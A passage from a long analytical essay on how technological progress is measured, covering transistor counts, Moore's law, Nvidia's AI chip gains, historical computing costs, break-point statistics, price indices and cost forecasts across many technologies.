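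The early part of the record also depends on how joined chips are counted. The secret F-14 processor had 74,442 transistors on 28 chips, with most of the transistors in memory. That is more than the Motorola 68000 had nine years later, so if a set of chips sold as one processor counts as one item, the record shows hardly any growth in the 1970s. At the other extreme, the start-up Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, and its 2020 version has 2.6 trillion transistors. Including it would raise the record to about 45 times the count of the largest ordinary die of the time.

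Counting transistors per square millimetre avoids these problems, but some chips now have many layers of transistors, which raises the count. A Micron flash memory die from 2022 has about 4.9 billion transistors per square millimetre, roughly 25 times the density of the best processors. Those transistors are spread over 232 layers, each with only about 21 million per square millimetre.

Record chips are also unusual. In a 1979 paper, Moore plotted Intel's recent products against the maximum that technology allowed, and most had between a tenth and a thousandth as many transistors. The record can also rise just because companies release more designs, which gives more chances for a high count. Following one product line avoids this problem. The main processor in Apple's phones went from 1 billion transistors in 2013 to 6.9 billion in 2018 and 19 billion in 2023. The count doubled every 1.8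 years on average in the first five years and every 3.4 years in the next five.

Growth in memory chip capacity slowed earlier. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* cites a standard textbook on the capacity of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. For twenty years, capacity quadrupled with each new generation, every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. From 1998 the doubling time was two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. DRAM uses one transistor per bit, so its capacity is also a transistor count.

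### Irregular growth

Tuomi disputes that transistor counts ever doubled at a constant rate. He plotted all of Intel's processors from 1971 to the late 1990s, including cheaper versions, and fitted three trends. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 came out in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. He also tested the popular claim that the count doubles every 18 months. At that rate, 2,250 transistors in 1971 would have become about 1.5 billion in 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

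This is strong evidence against a doubling time of 18 months, but weaker evidence against two years. The two-year rule predicts 52 million transistors for 2000, about a quarter too many. The 54-month figure also depends on including every version of a chip, since a cheap model released late in a product's life flattens the trend. Comparing only the first Pentium of 1993 with the first Pentium II of 1997 gives a doubling time of about 38 months. Two years is a good average from 1971 to 2000, although transistor counts on Intel's processors rarely grew at that pace for long. In Tuomi's data, growth slowed for a long period, then recovered rapidly when cache moved onto the die.

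Tuomi also found that most charts of Moore's law come with no explanation of how the chips were dated. The 16-kilobit DRAM was available in 1976, but its sales peaked around 1983. Dating every chip by peak sales instead of launch shifts the line sideways without changing its slope much, but mixing the two methods can change the slope a lot. Suppose the true count doubles every two years, and so grows 1,024-fold in twenty years. If a chart dates the first chip by peak sales, seven years after its launch, and the last chip by launch, the same growth appears to take 13 years, with a doubling time of 1.3 years.

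Burg and Ausubel looked for a pattern in the irregularity by comparing three models of the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. The first model had a doubling time that was constant except for one change, the second had two S-shaped curves, and the third had six. They scored the models with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the models scored −26, −40 and −46, respectively.

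In the six-curve model, density rose in bursts centered on 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. Each time, it rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely changed for at least three. The 1999 burst was the quickest, which suggests that the fast growth the table shows for the 1990s was partly real. Anyone who studied the few years before 1999 would have correctly seen density growth speed up, but the acceleration was temporary.

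There are reasons to doubt the exact number of bursts. The algorithm that picked them out was designed to find steep stretches followed by flat ones. Six S-curves need 18 parameters, and there are at most 55 yearly data points. A record from one or two companies will also move in steps, because a new manufacturing process arrives only every few years. Nor do the fitted ceilings limit later progress. The two-curve model levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, but Intel passed that in 2015 and Apple reached 139 million in 2021. (Burg and Ausubel did expect one or two more bursts.)

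The data end in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and die sizes the following year. Intel introduced its 14-nanometre process around that time and was still using it for new desktop processors in 2021. Published counts therefore omit the industry's best-known company during a long slow period, while Apple and Nvidia continued to publish theirs. This survivorship bias in reporting makes recent growth look faster than it was across the industry.

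Companies may also have made the trend more regular by aiming for it. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions based on Moore's law became production goals, which then seemed to confirm the law, although he thought its reputation was better than its performance. Tuomi doubts that the law drove the industry at all. If the law did drive the industry, a steady doubling time would reflect what companies planned and could afford as much as what the technology allowed.

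### Metric switching

Until the early 2000s, buyers often judged a processor by its clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second. Tuomi cites figures for desktop computers in which clock speed rose about fourfold in the first decade, somewhat less than tenfold from 1986 to 1995, and much faster after that. The exponential growth stopped in 2004. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, included a trend line for clock speed up to 2016, based on a 2002 industry forecast. Rieber notes that actual speeds fell well short of it.

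Transistor counts kept growing because manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Attention then moved to the number of cores. But many tasks cannot be divided efficiently, and two cores run these more slowly than one core that is twice as fast. More recently, the favored measure has been the number of low-precision operations per second, which matters for artificial intelligence.

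Metric switching is survivorship bias applied to measures instead of products. Once clock speed stalls, it disappears from the charts and a measure that is still growing replaces it. This hides slowdowns and can also imitate acceleration if each new measure grows faster than the last. Clock speed rose roughly tenfold in a decade around 1990, transistor counts rise about 32-fold in a decade at Moore's second rate, and Nvidia reports a thousandfold gain in a decade for its AI chips. Someone who followed whichever measure was popular would see continuously compounded growth of 23% a year, then 35%, then 69%, even if each measure had grown at a constant rate.

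### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's figure comes from a talk by its chief scientist, Bill Dally. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on the company's blog, presents it as progress for a "post-Moore's law era". The law is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), give a single chip's performance when running a trained AI model. Performance rises from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100 of 2022, a factor of 1,015. The chart's vertical axis is linear, so even steady exponential growth would curve sharply upwards.

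The talk breaks the gain into factors that multiply together. A later version of the slide, published by the National Academies, extends them to the 2024 B200, which reaches 20,000.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share of the gain on a log scale | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× |
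| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× |
| Die size | | | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× |

The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers and the H100 can work with 8-bit numbers, which need much smaller circuits. Complex instructions make the chip multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so it does less fetching and decoding of commands. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The chip's quoted speed includes the skipped operations, so this factor of two applies only to models with enough zeros in the right places.

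By this accounting, better manufacturing alone would have doubled performance only about every 7.6 years. Excluding the shorter formats reduces the total gain to 62.5-fold and lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.7 years. Excluding sparsity as well reduces the gain to 31-fold, which is almost exactly Moore's two-year pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that floating-point operations per second on graphics processors grew at a similar rate, doubling about every 2.3 years, or increasing 20-fold in a decade.

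The division is debatable. The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributes only a factor of 4 to shorter number formats and about 100 to chip architecture. Its factor of 4 comes from cutting the number of bits from 32 to 8. Nvidia's 16 is probably the square of 4, because a multiplying circuit's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

Nvidia's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing also seems low. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times as many as the K20X's 7.1 billion, mostly because its transistors are smaller. If all the extra transistors count as a manufacturing gain, manufacturing's share of the total gain rises from 13% to about a third on a log scale. The remaining 90-fold gain must still come from each transistor doing more of this particular kind of work.

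The gains were uneven. Nvidia's figures imply a doubling time of 1.7 years from 2012 to 2016, 0.7 years from 2016 to 2020 and 1.0 year from 2020 to 2024. Nvidia introduced matrix instructions, 8-bit operations and sparsity during the fastest period. The acceleration was real for anyone running AI models that tolerate low precision, but it was of little use to scientists whose calculations need 32 or 64 bits.

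Performance rose fivefold in two years from Nvidia's H100 to its B200. Nvidia attributes a doubling to 4-bit numbers, another doubling to using twice as much silicon, and only a 20% gain to a better manufacturing process. The gains from shorter number formats will run out first, since the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

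## Computing speed and cost since the nineteenth century

A measure of performance, such as calculations per second, applies to machines built with gears, relays or vacuum tubes as well as those built with transistors. Unlike transistor counts, it can therefore extend the record back to the nineteenth century and remain usable when one kind of machine replaces another.

In 2006 the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee compiled a well-known collection of such data. For storing, sending and calculating with information, it tracks both raw performance (storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and instructions per second) and performance per dollar. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Magee (2007) describes the aim as tracking technical capability, regardless of how widely people used a product or how large its social impact was. This removes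 the main weakness of lists of inventions, since nobody has to judge which machines were important.

### Testing six series against an exponential

Koh and Magee thought that all six trends were roughly exponential. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on the record-setting machines alone. They kept only the records because the data have many gaps, and it is easier to follow the best machine of each period than all of them. Their model of performance y at time t is

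log y(t) = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + noise

The shape parameter λ determines how the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes α + βt, a straight line on a log scale, so growth is exponential. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is negative and slower if it is positive. The doubling time changes by 0.693λ years per year. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of seven years would shrink by about 0.7 years each decade and reach zero after about a century. Performance would then be infinite, so growth cannot follow a curve of this kind indefinitely.

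Koh and Magee had also treated the errors around their trend as independent. But a machine that is unusually good for its date keeps the record above the trend for years. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed errors at nearby dates to be correlated, with the correlation fading exponentially as the dates move apart. Ignoring this correlation would make a few lucky years look like a change in the trend.

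In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, so the exponential failed. The margins of error were too wide to determine when the curves would reach infinity.

Nagy and colleagues also tried two other accelerating curves: Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and two exponentials joined at a breakpoint. They compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for each extra parameter. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except raw bandwidth, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three curves.

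Computing progress keeps speeding up if it follows a hyperbola or a double exponential, whereas a two-part trend means it sped up once and has been steady since. The three curves are nearly the same over the period with data but diverge widely afterwards. Nagy and colleagues expected the two-part trend to predict poorly, because a technology that has changed pace once could do so again, but they also warned that they had not tested any of their fits on new data.

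Their appendix suggests a mechanism for the hyperbola. If an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last one is ready, its arrival date is the latest of many random dates. With some further assumptions about cost, extreme value statistics then give the formula above. But the same derivation works for λ of either sign, so it does not explain why progress should accelerate.

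Keeping only records could in principle have made progress appear to speed up when the number of machines suddenly grew, because the best of many machines is likely to outperform the best of a few. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that manufacturers had built about 1,500 calculators by 1890 and another 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. But this effect is small compared with the roughly two trillion-fold rise in computing speed that Nordhaus found between 1850 and 2006. If one standard deviation among competing designs is a factor of three in speed, having 100 designs instead of 10 raises the expected record about threefold.

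### A break around 1945

Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from manual calculation to the computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is about that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Nordhaus did not restrict his trends to record-setting devices. The table shows his continuous rates of decline in the inflation-adjusted price of a unit of computing power, and the halving times calculated from them.

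| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The break around 1945 is very large. Nordhaus dated it to 1944 using a statistical search, although nearby years fit almost as well. Before then, the best machines calculated only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan at addition. In their Tokyo contest, the champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, and the operator took 120.

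The early data are crude. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ threefold. But a threefold error spread over forty years would change the annual growth rate by less than three percentage points, compared with the jump of more than forty points in 1945.

He also had to link different performance tests, because modern benchmarks had never been run on adding machines. To check whether errors had built up across the links, he tested a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer on additions and multiplications and found it 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation. His linked index gave 410 billion for the same machine, which is very close for an index covering a century and a half.

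In the table, progress jumped in 1945, slowed for forty years, jumped again around 1985 and then slowed a little. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. The pattern does not look much like a hyperbola, in which the halving time would shrink steadily.

### Why the best of several steady technologies accelerates

Both jumps came at about the time one kind of machine was replacing another. Electronics displaced mechanical calculators in the 1940s, and microprocessors spread through the computer industry in the 1980s. Such replacements can make overall progress accelerate even if each technology improves at a constant pace.

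Suppose an old technology doubles its performance every eight years and reaches 32 units in 1940. A new technology appears that year with only 4 units, but it doubles every two years and catches up in 1948.

| Year | Old technology | New technology | Best available | Doubling time of the best over the previous 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 32 | 4 | 32 | 8.0 years |
| 1948 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 8.0 years |
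| 1956 | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.6 years |
| 1964 | 256 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 2.4 years |
| 1972 | 512 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 2.0 years |

On a log scale, each technology's performance follows a straight line, and the best available performance, called the envelope, follows whichever line is higher. A technology that starts behind can overtake only if its line is steeper, so the envelope can bend upward but never downward. In the last column, averaging over twenty years makes the sudden change of 1948 look like a gradual acceleration. Someone who fitted a single smooth curve to this record would probably reject the exponential, as did Nagy and colleagues, who did not fit each technology separately.

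For users, the faster growth is real. Someone in 1948 who projected eight-year doublings would have expected to be able to buy 512 units in 1972, but could actually have bought 512 times that number. However, the envelope will bend again only if a third, even faster technology arrives, and the past data don't guarantee that one will.

Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, divided the history of computing performance per dollar into three periods in *What Next?* (1999), the text of his Turing Award talk. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors (1890 to 1960), every 2.3 years with discrete electronics (1955 to 1985), and every year from 1985 with chips that hold very many transistors. Gray wrote that progress seemed to be accelerating, but the doubling time was constant within each period, so all the acceleration came from the changes of technology.

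Real technologies rarely stay on straight lines for long. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) argues that each one follows an S-curve of slow growth, then fast growth, then saturation, while a general capability such as computation grows exponentially across them all. The overall trend can be a pure exponential only if the older technologies slow down. If they kept their pace until something faster overtook them, the overall growth rate would rise. If they slow down before a successor is ready, the overall growth rate falls for a while, which may be what happened in the 1970s.

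There is at least one good case of acceleration within a single technology. Chipmakers measure progress by the time they need to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which halves the area of a circuit element. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that Intel took an average of 2.9 years per step from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. The chips were made on silicon throughout. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) traces the change to a US research consortium that drew up a shared roadmap in the early 1990s to speed up the industry. Intel was also catching up with memory makers. In 1991 it introduced a generation of chips three years after they did, and it drew level only in 1997. The faster pace ended in 2014, and Intel's next step took about five years.

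### Searching for a breakpoint

A bend in a chart can also come from chance. If an analyst chooses a possible break date in advance and tests it at the usual 5% level, the test will find a false break in a straight trend with random noise one time in twenty. But analysts usually try every date and report the best one, which makes a false break much more likely.

Testing many dates for a break in a trend raises the chance of a false positive, by an amount that depends on how similar the tests are. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. But tests for breaks in 1984 and 1985 are far from independent, because they use nearly the same data. If the data are evenly spaced with independent noise, and the model fits two trend lines that meet at the break, searching the middle 70% of dates finds a "significant" bend in a truly straight trend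 nearly one time in five.

The econometrician Donald Andrews addressed this in 1993 with a test now often called sup-F. It calculates the usual F statistic, which measures how much a break improves the fit, for every candidate date, then compares the largest value with the maximum that chance alone would produce. For a change in the average level of a long series, the 5% threshold is about 3.8 if the date is fixed in advance and about 8.7 if it is the best date in the middle 70% of the series. For trend lines that join at the break, the threshold rises only to about 6.4, because moving the join by a few years hardly changes the fit.

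Instead of using sup-F, Nagy and colleagues counted the break date as one of two extra parameters, which sets the threshold at about 6.0. This is slightly too lenient. Under the same simple assumptions, the false positive rate is about 6% instead of 5%, or closer to 10% if the search covers dates near both ends of the record. Persistent errors are a bigger concern. The model includes an estimate of how long errors last, but this estimate is usually too low for short records, which makes the test reject the exponential too often. The six rejections are also not independent, because the cost series for each task covers many of the same technologies as its performance series.

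Nordhaus's breaks pass easily. Besides searching for the best single year, he tested for a change at fixed ten-year intervals, and in that test the changes in 1945 and 1985 have t-statistics of 6.8 and 6.3. Squaring these gives F statistics of about 46 and 40, far above any of the thresholds. Even if machines from the same period share errors, so that the true figures are much lower, chance is a poor explanation. (None of these tests can show that a change was abrupt, however, because a smooth curve will also fail a test for a single straight line.)

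### Single processors and supercomputers after 1999

Data from after a trend was fitted test it better than any threshold does. Gray's talk is a convenient starting point because he gave his numbers just before the pattern changed. If performance per dollar had kept doubling every year, a dollar in 2025 would have bought about 67 million times as much computing as in 1999, and continued acceleration would have meant an even larger increase. With a doubling time of two years, a dollar would have bought about 8,000 times as much.

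Growth in the speed of single processors slowed first. Flamm analyzed Intel desktop processors on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of programs that includes compression, chess and weather prediction. On the integer programs, which do little heavy arithmetic, performance rose 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, about 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016, so the doubling time lengthened from 1.5 years to 2.4 and then 4.4. On the more mathematical programs, the doubling time lengthened from 1.4 years to 3.1 between the first and last periods.

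Heat stopped clock speeds from rising after about 2004. Manufacturers added cores instead, but if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores cannot make the program more than ten times as fast.

Supercomputers run highly parallel work, so their speed kept growing rapidly for longer. On the TOP500 list, the fastest machine went from 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Speed then doubled slightly faster, reaching 33.9 million billion in June 2013. By June 2025 the record was 1.74 billion billion, a doubling time of 2.1 years since 2013. These figures overstate the improvement in the technology, because a laboratory can also gain speed by buying a larger machine. The 2006 record holder had 131,072 processors. Nordhaus also suspected that designers tuned their machines to the benchmark.

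Neither measure includes price, although Gray's did. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data with newer processors in 2014 and found that instructions per second per dollar were still growing exponentially. They relied on a chart rather than a formal test, but the chart does not show the continued upward bend that hyperbolic growth would produce. The cost of hard disk space fell exponentially for about thirty years, rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011, and then stayed comparatively flat for the next few years.

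### A slowdown that came partly from the price index

According to the official US Producer Price Index, microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009 and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues argue that much of this slowdown came from how prices are chosen for the index.

The index compares the price of each chip with the price of the same chip in the previous period, so improvements that arrive with new products count only if they push down the prices of old ones. Suppose a chip costs $200, and a year later Intel sells one that is twice as fast for $200. The index records the improvement if Intel cuts the old chip to $100, but it records no change if Intel leaves the old chip at $200, even though a buyer now gets twice the performance for the same money.

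Intel became less likely to cut the list prices of its desktop chips soon after releasing them. It cut the price of every chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of later ones. Intel may have given discounts that did not appear on its price list, but outsiders cannot tell.

Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and uses that estimate to track the price of a given quality over time. They measured quality by SPEC performance and used only prices from early in each chip's life. Their index fell 42% a year from 2000 to 2004, 46% from 2004 to 2009 and 42% from 2009 to 2013, with no slowdown. Unlike most of the selection effects discussed so far, this one made steady progress look as if it had nearly stopped.

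Flamm disputes the result. He thinks the rate most likely appears unchanged because a benchmark score leaves out other features that affect what a chip costs to make and what buyers will pay for it. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the benchmark with technical features such as clock speed and cache size, their estimate for 2009 to 2013 dropped to 14% a year. They reply that a regression on these features depends too much on clock speed, which had stalled while performance kept rising.

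Dividing price by performance avoids most of this argument. Newly introduced Intel chips became about 11% cheaper each year, and their benchmark performance, including the gains from extra cores, rose 29% a year between 2004 and 2013. The price of a unit of performance therefore fell about 31% a year, halving every 1.9 years. From 2000 to 2004, when performance rose 41% a year, it halved every 1.5 years. By this measure, the decline in price slowed, but much less than the official index showed. The hedonic index falls faster than this measure because buyers paid a large premium for speed. In most of its later regressions, a 1% faster chip cost 2% to 3% more.

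The slowdown was clearer in other chips. Flamm cites a Bank of Korea index in which DRAM export prices fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year until 2016. Three companies made most of the world's DRAM by then, so weaker competition may explain part of the change. Companies that design chips but outsource their manufacture also complained that the cost per transistor had stopped falling around 2012. Nvidia and AMD skipped a manufacturing generation and waited five years for the next one.

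### AI chips by Gray's measure

AI chips are the most likely place to find Gray's yearly doubling today. Choosing them involves some selection, since Gray followed general-purpose computers and AI chips are the part of the industry that has grown fastest. The speeds Nvidia quotes doubled about once a year from 2012 to 2024, partly because its chips moved to shorter number formats. But Gray multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a 4-bit operation counts for an eighth of a 32-bit one. By that measure, performance rose about 630-fold over the same period, doubling every 1.3 years. Including Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip, quoted at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, leaves the average at 1.3 years.

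Gray also divided speed by price. If the B200 of 2024 costs five times as much as the K20X of 2012, the doubling time becomes 1.7 years, or 2.0 years without the factor of two for sparsity. Epoch AI's 2023 study of machine learning hardware, which compared chips at a fixed number format, found that computation per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years. That rate is about half the pace Gray reported in 1999, and only slightly faster than the 2.3 years he gave for the computers of 1955 to 1985.

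## Improvement rates across many technologies

People keep unusually good records of computing partly because it has improved so fast. Few have tracked chemicals, electric motors or bridges as closely. A wider sample shows how unusual computing's pace is. It also shows how much the pace of an ordinary technology varies by chance, which we need to know to judge whether a recent change is more than chance.

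### The Performance Curve Database

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assembled cost series for 66 technologies. All but a few came from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of historical cost records that Béla Nagy and collaborators developed at the Santa Fe Institute. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because the data were available. Our World in Data republishes the series in *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, which lists about ten published works and some personal communications as the sources.

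The sample is wider than computing alone, but far from random. Chemicals and metals supply 43 of the 66 series, energy ten, and computer hardware only four. Most of the chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The oil shock a year later raised the cost of many chemical raw materials, so a book from 1980 would probably have shown slower progress. Other flaws in the data understate progress. Television sets, for example, became much better as well as cheaper, but the data record only the price.

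Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they tested whether each cost series had a downward trend and dropped those that failed at the 10% significance level. This removed 13 series:

- crude oil, motor gasoline, onshore gas pipelines, gas-fired power, nuclear electricity and Brazilian ethanol
- US corn, refined cane sugar and gas cookers
- magnesium, carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid and sodium hydrosulfite

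Only some of these technologies were failures. Nuclear electricity became about 13% more expensive each year. Brazilian ethanol became about 5% cheaper each year, but its price varied so much that the test could not rule out chance as the reason for the decline.

The table compares the groups, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each series. The rates are yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, so a rate of 50% means cost falls 39% in a year.

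| Group | Series | Average yearly fall in cost | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 66 | 9% | 6% |
| Kept | 53 | 11% | 7% |
| Dropped | 13 | about 0% | 1% |
| All except computer hardware and DNA sequencing | 61 | 5% | 5% |

Dropping the 13 series raises the average rate by almost a quarter, but the choice of which fast technologies to include affects it more. The costs of transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell by between 36% and 84% a year. Among the other 61 technologies, the fastest decline was 12%, for polyester fibre. People who know technological progress mainly from computing have therefore seen much faster improvement than almost any other technology in the database shows.

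The significance test does not by itself make progress appear to speed up, because it keeps or drops each series as a whole. Averaging the series by calendar year would be riskier, because the mix of technologies changes over time. Chemicals, which improved by 6% or 7% a year, dominate the data before 1972, and DNA sequencing, which improved faster, enters only in 2001. The average would therefore rise even if every technology improved at a constant rate.

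### Random walks and hindcasts

Analysts usually fit Moore's law as a straight line with scatter around it, so that an unusually expensive year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond instead modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K, the volatility. Each shock lasts, because next year's change starts from this year's cost. The model is a useful null hypothesis because it describes how a cost record behaves when progress has not accelerated.

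To test the model, they made hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at some past date. From each possible starting year, they took the average change over the previous five years, extended it up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with the actual cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error after τ years is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/5)

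The first term comes from new shocks and the second from estimating the drift from only five yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the terms are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the squared error comes from not knowing the true drift.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to have the same sign, so Farmer and Lafond carried a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next. Using θ = 0.63 for every technology matched the errors, though direct estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25. Short series give poor estimates of θ, which may explain the gap, but real changes in the drift would also make forecasts worse than expected.

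Two of the results suggest that such changes in pace were modest. First, forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16, by about as much as a constant drift implies. If technologies often changed pace, short windows should have given the best forecasts. Second, forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias in either direction. If acceleration were common, costs should have fallen faster than forecast. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few series are long enough to test this.

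The hindcasts are not perfectly out-of-sample, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each complete series, including the years they then forecast. A technology whose early gains later reversed was more likely to be dropped. This selection should have hidden some slowdowns, so it cannot explain why progress fell short of the forecasts at long horizons.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasts that used production data in this way were only slightly more accurate than those from the random walk in time, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Unexpected booms in production therefore explain few of the forecast errors.

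### How much change chance can produce

The transistor cost series has a drift of −0.50 and a yearly volatility of 0.24. Suppose an analyst compares the average yearly change in two successive five-year periods. If the shocks are independent, each average has a variance of 0.24²/5, and the difference between them has twice that variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. If the drift is constant, the difference will be within 0.30 of zero (1.96 standard deviations) in 95% of cases.

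That margin is wide. A change from −0.35 to −0.65 a year would only just reach the threshold, even though it would cut the time for the cost to halve from 2.0 years to 1.1.

Autocorrelation widens the margin because neighbouring yearly changes tend to move in the same direction, so they cancel out less. For transistors, θ is 0.19, which gives neighbouring changes a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.18. The sum of five independent changes has a variance of 5K². Correlation within the four neighbouring pairs raises it to (5 + 8 × 0.18)K², or about 6.5K². Another correlated pair straddles the boundary between the two periods, which slightly offsets the effect on the threshold, and the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.33. With the shared θ of 0.63, it would be 0.38.

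The table applies the simpler calculation, with independent shocks, to several technologies.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Change needed between two five-year averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

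For four of the six, the required change is larger than the drift, so even a doubling of the pace could be due to chance. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Across the 53 improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises by about 0.76 for each unit of improvement rate. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. In either case, chance produces the largest swings in pace in the technologies that attract the most interest.

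The DRAM export prices that Flamm cites stopped falling after 2011, which makes them a good test case. In log units, the yearly change went from −0.48 in 2005–2011 to +0.02 in 2011–2016, a difference of 0.50. Given the volatility in the table and the DRAM series' own θ of 0.14, a difference between periods of these lengths must exceed about 0.49 to be significant. So even a complete halt in price declines is barely significant, and this test overstates its significance because whoever chose the dates had already seen the prices.

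The test also misses real changes. If the pace of transistor improvement truly rose by 0.30 a year, a comparison of two five-year periods would detect it only about half the time. With ten-year periods, a rise of 0.21 would be detected as often. Testing many technologies also produces false positives. Among 53 series with constant drifts, one or two should show a "significant" speedup in any given comparison.

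### Estimates from patents

Cost and performance records cover only a small part of technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee had measured performance trends for 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), they estimated rates for the rest using the network of citations between patents.

Singh and colleagues first divided technology into domains. US patents before 2015 carried codes from both an American and an international classification system, and each domain consists of the patents that share one pair of codes. They discarded pairs that overlapped less than chance would predict, assigned patents with several pairs to the largest one, and kept domains with at least 100 patents. This produced 1,757 domains containing 97% of the roughly five million patents granted between 1976 and 2015.

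The predictor is a patent's centrality, which measures how often the patent lies on chains of citations connecting other patents. Older patents and those in fields that cite heavily would score higher for reasons unrelated to progress. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the citations a thousand times, keeping the number and age of each patent's citations the same, and compared each patent's real score with its scores in the shuffled versions. They then ranked each patent against others granted in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

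In earlier work on the 30 measured technologies, average centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. The fitted equation is

rate = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × a small correction

where X is the average centrality of a domain's patents three years after they were granted. Before the correction, values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for X give rates of 4%, 15% and 54% a year.

The estimated rates average 19% a year, but more than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5%, and 83% by less than 25%. Candles improve by 2.8% a year, pharmaceuticals by 7%, batteries and fuel cells by 13%, and semiconductor devices by 43%. In 201 domains, or 11%, the rate exceeds the 36.5% previously measured for integrated circuits. Of these, 106 are in computers and communications, where about 61% of domains exceed that rate, compared with 6% of all other domains. The 20 fastest-improving domains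 all involve software, and the fastest, the management of client-server networks, improves by 229% a year.

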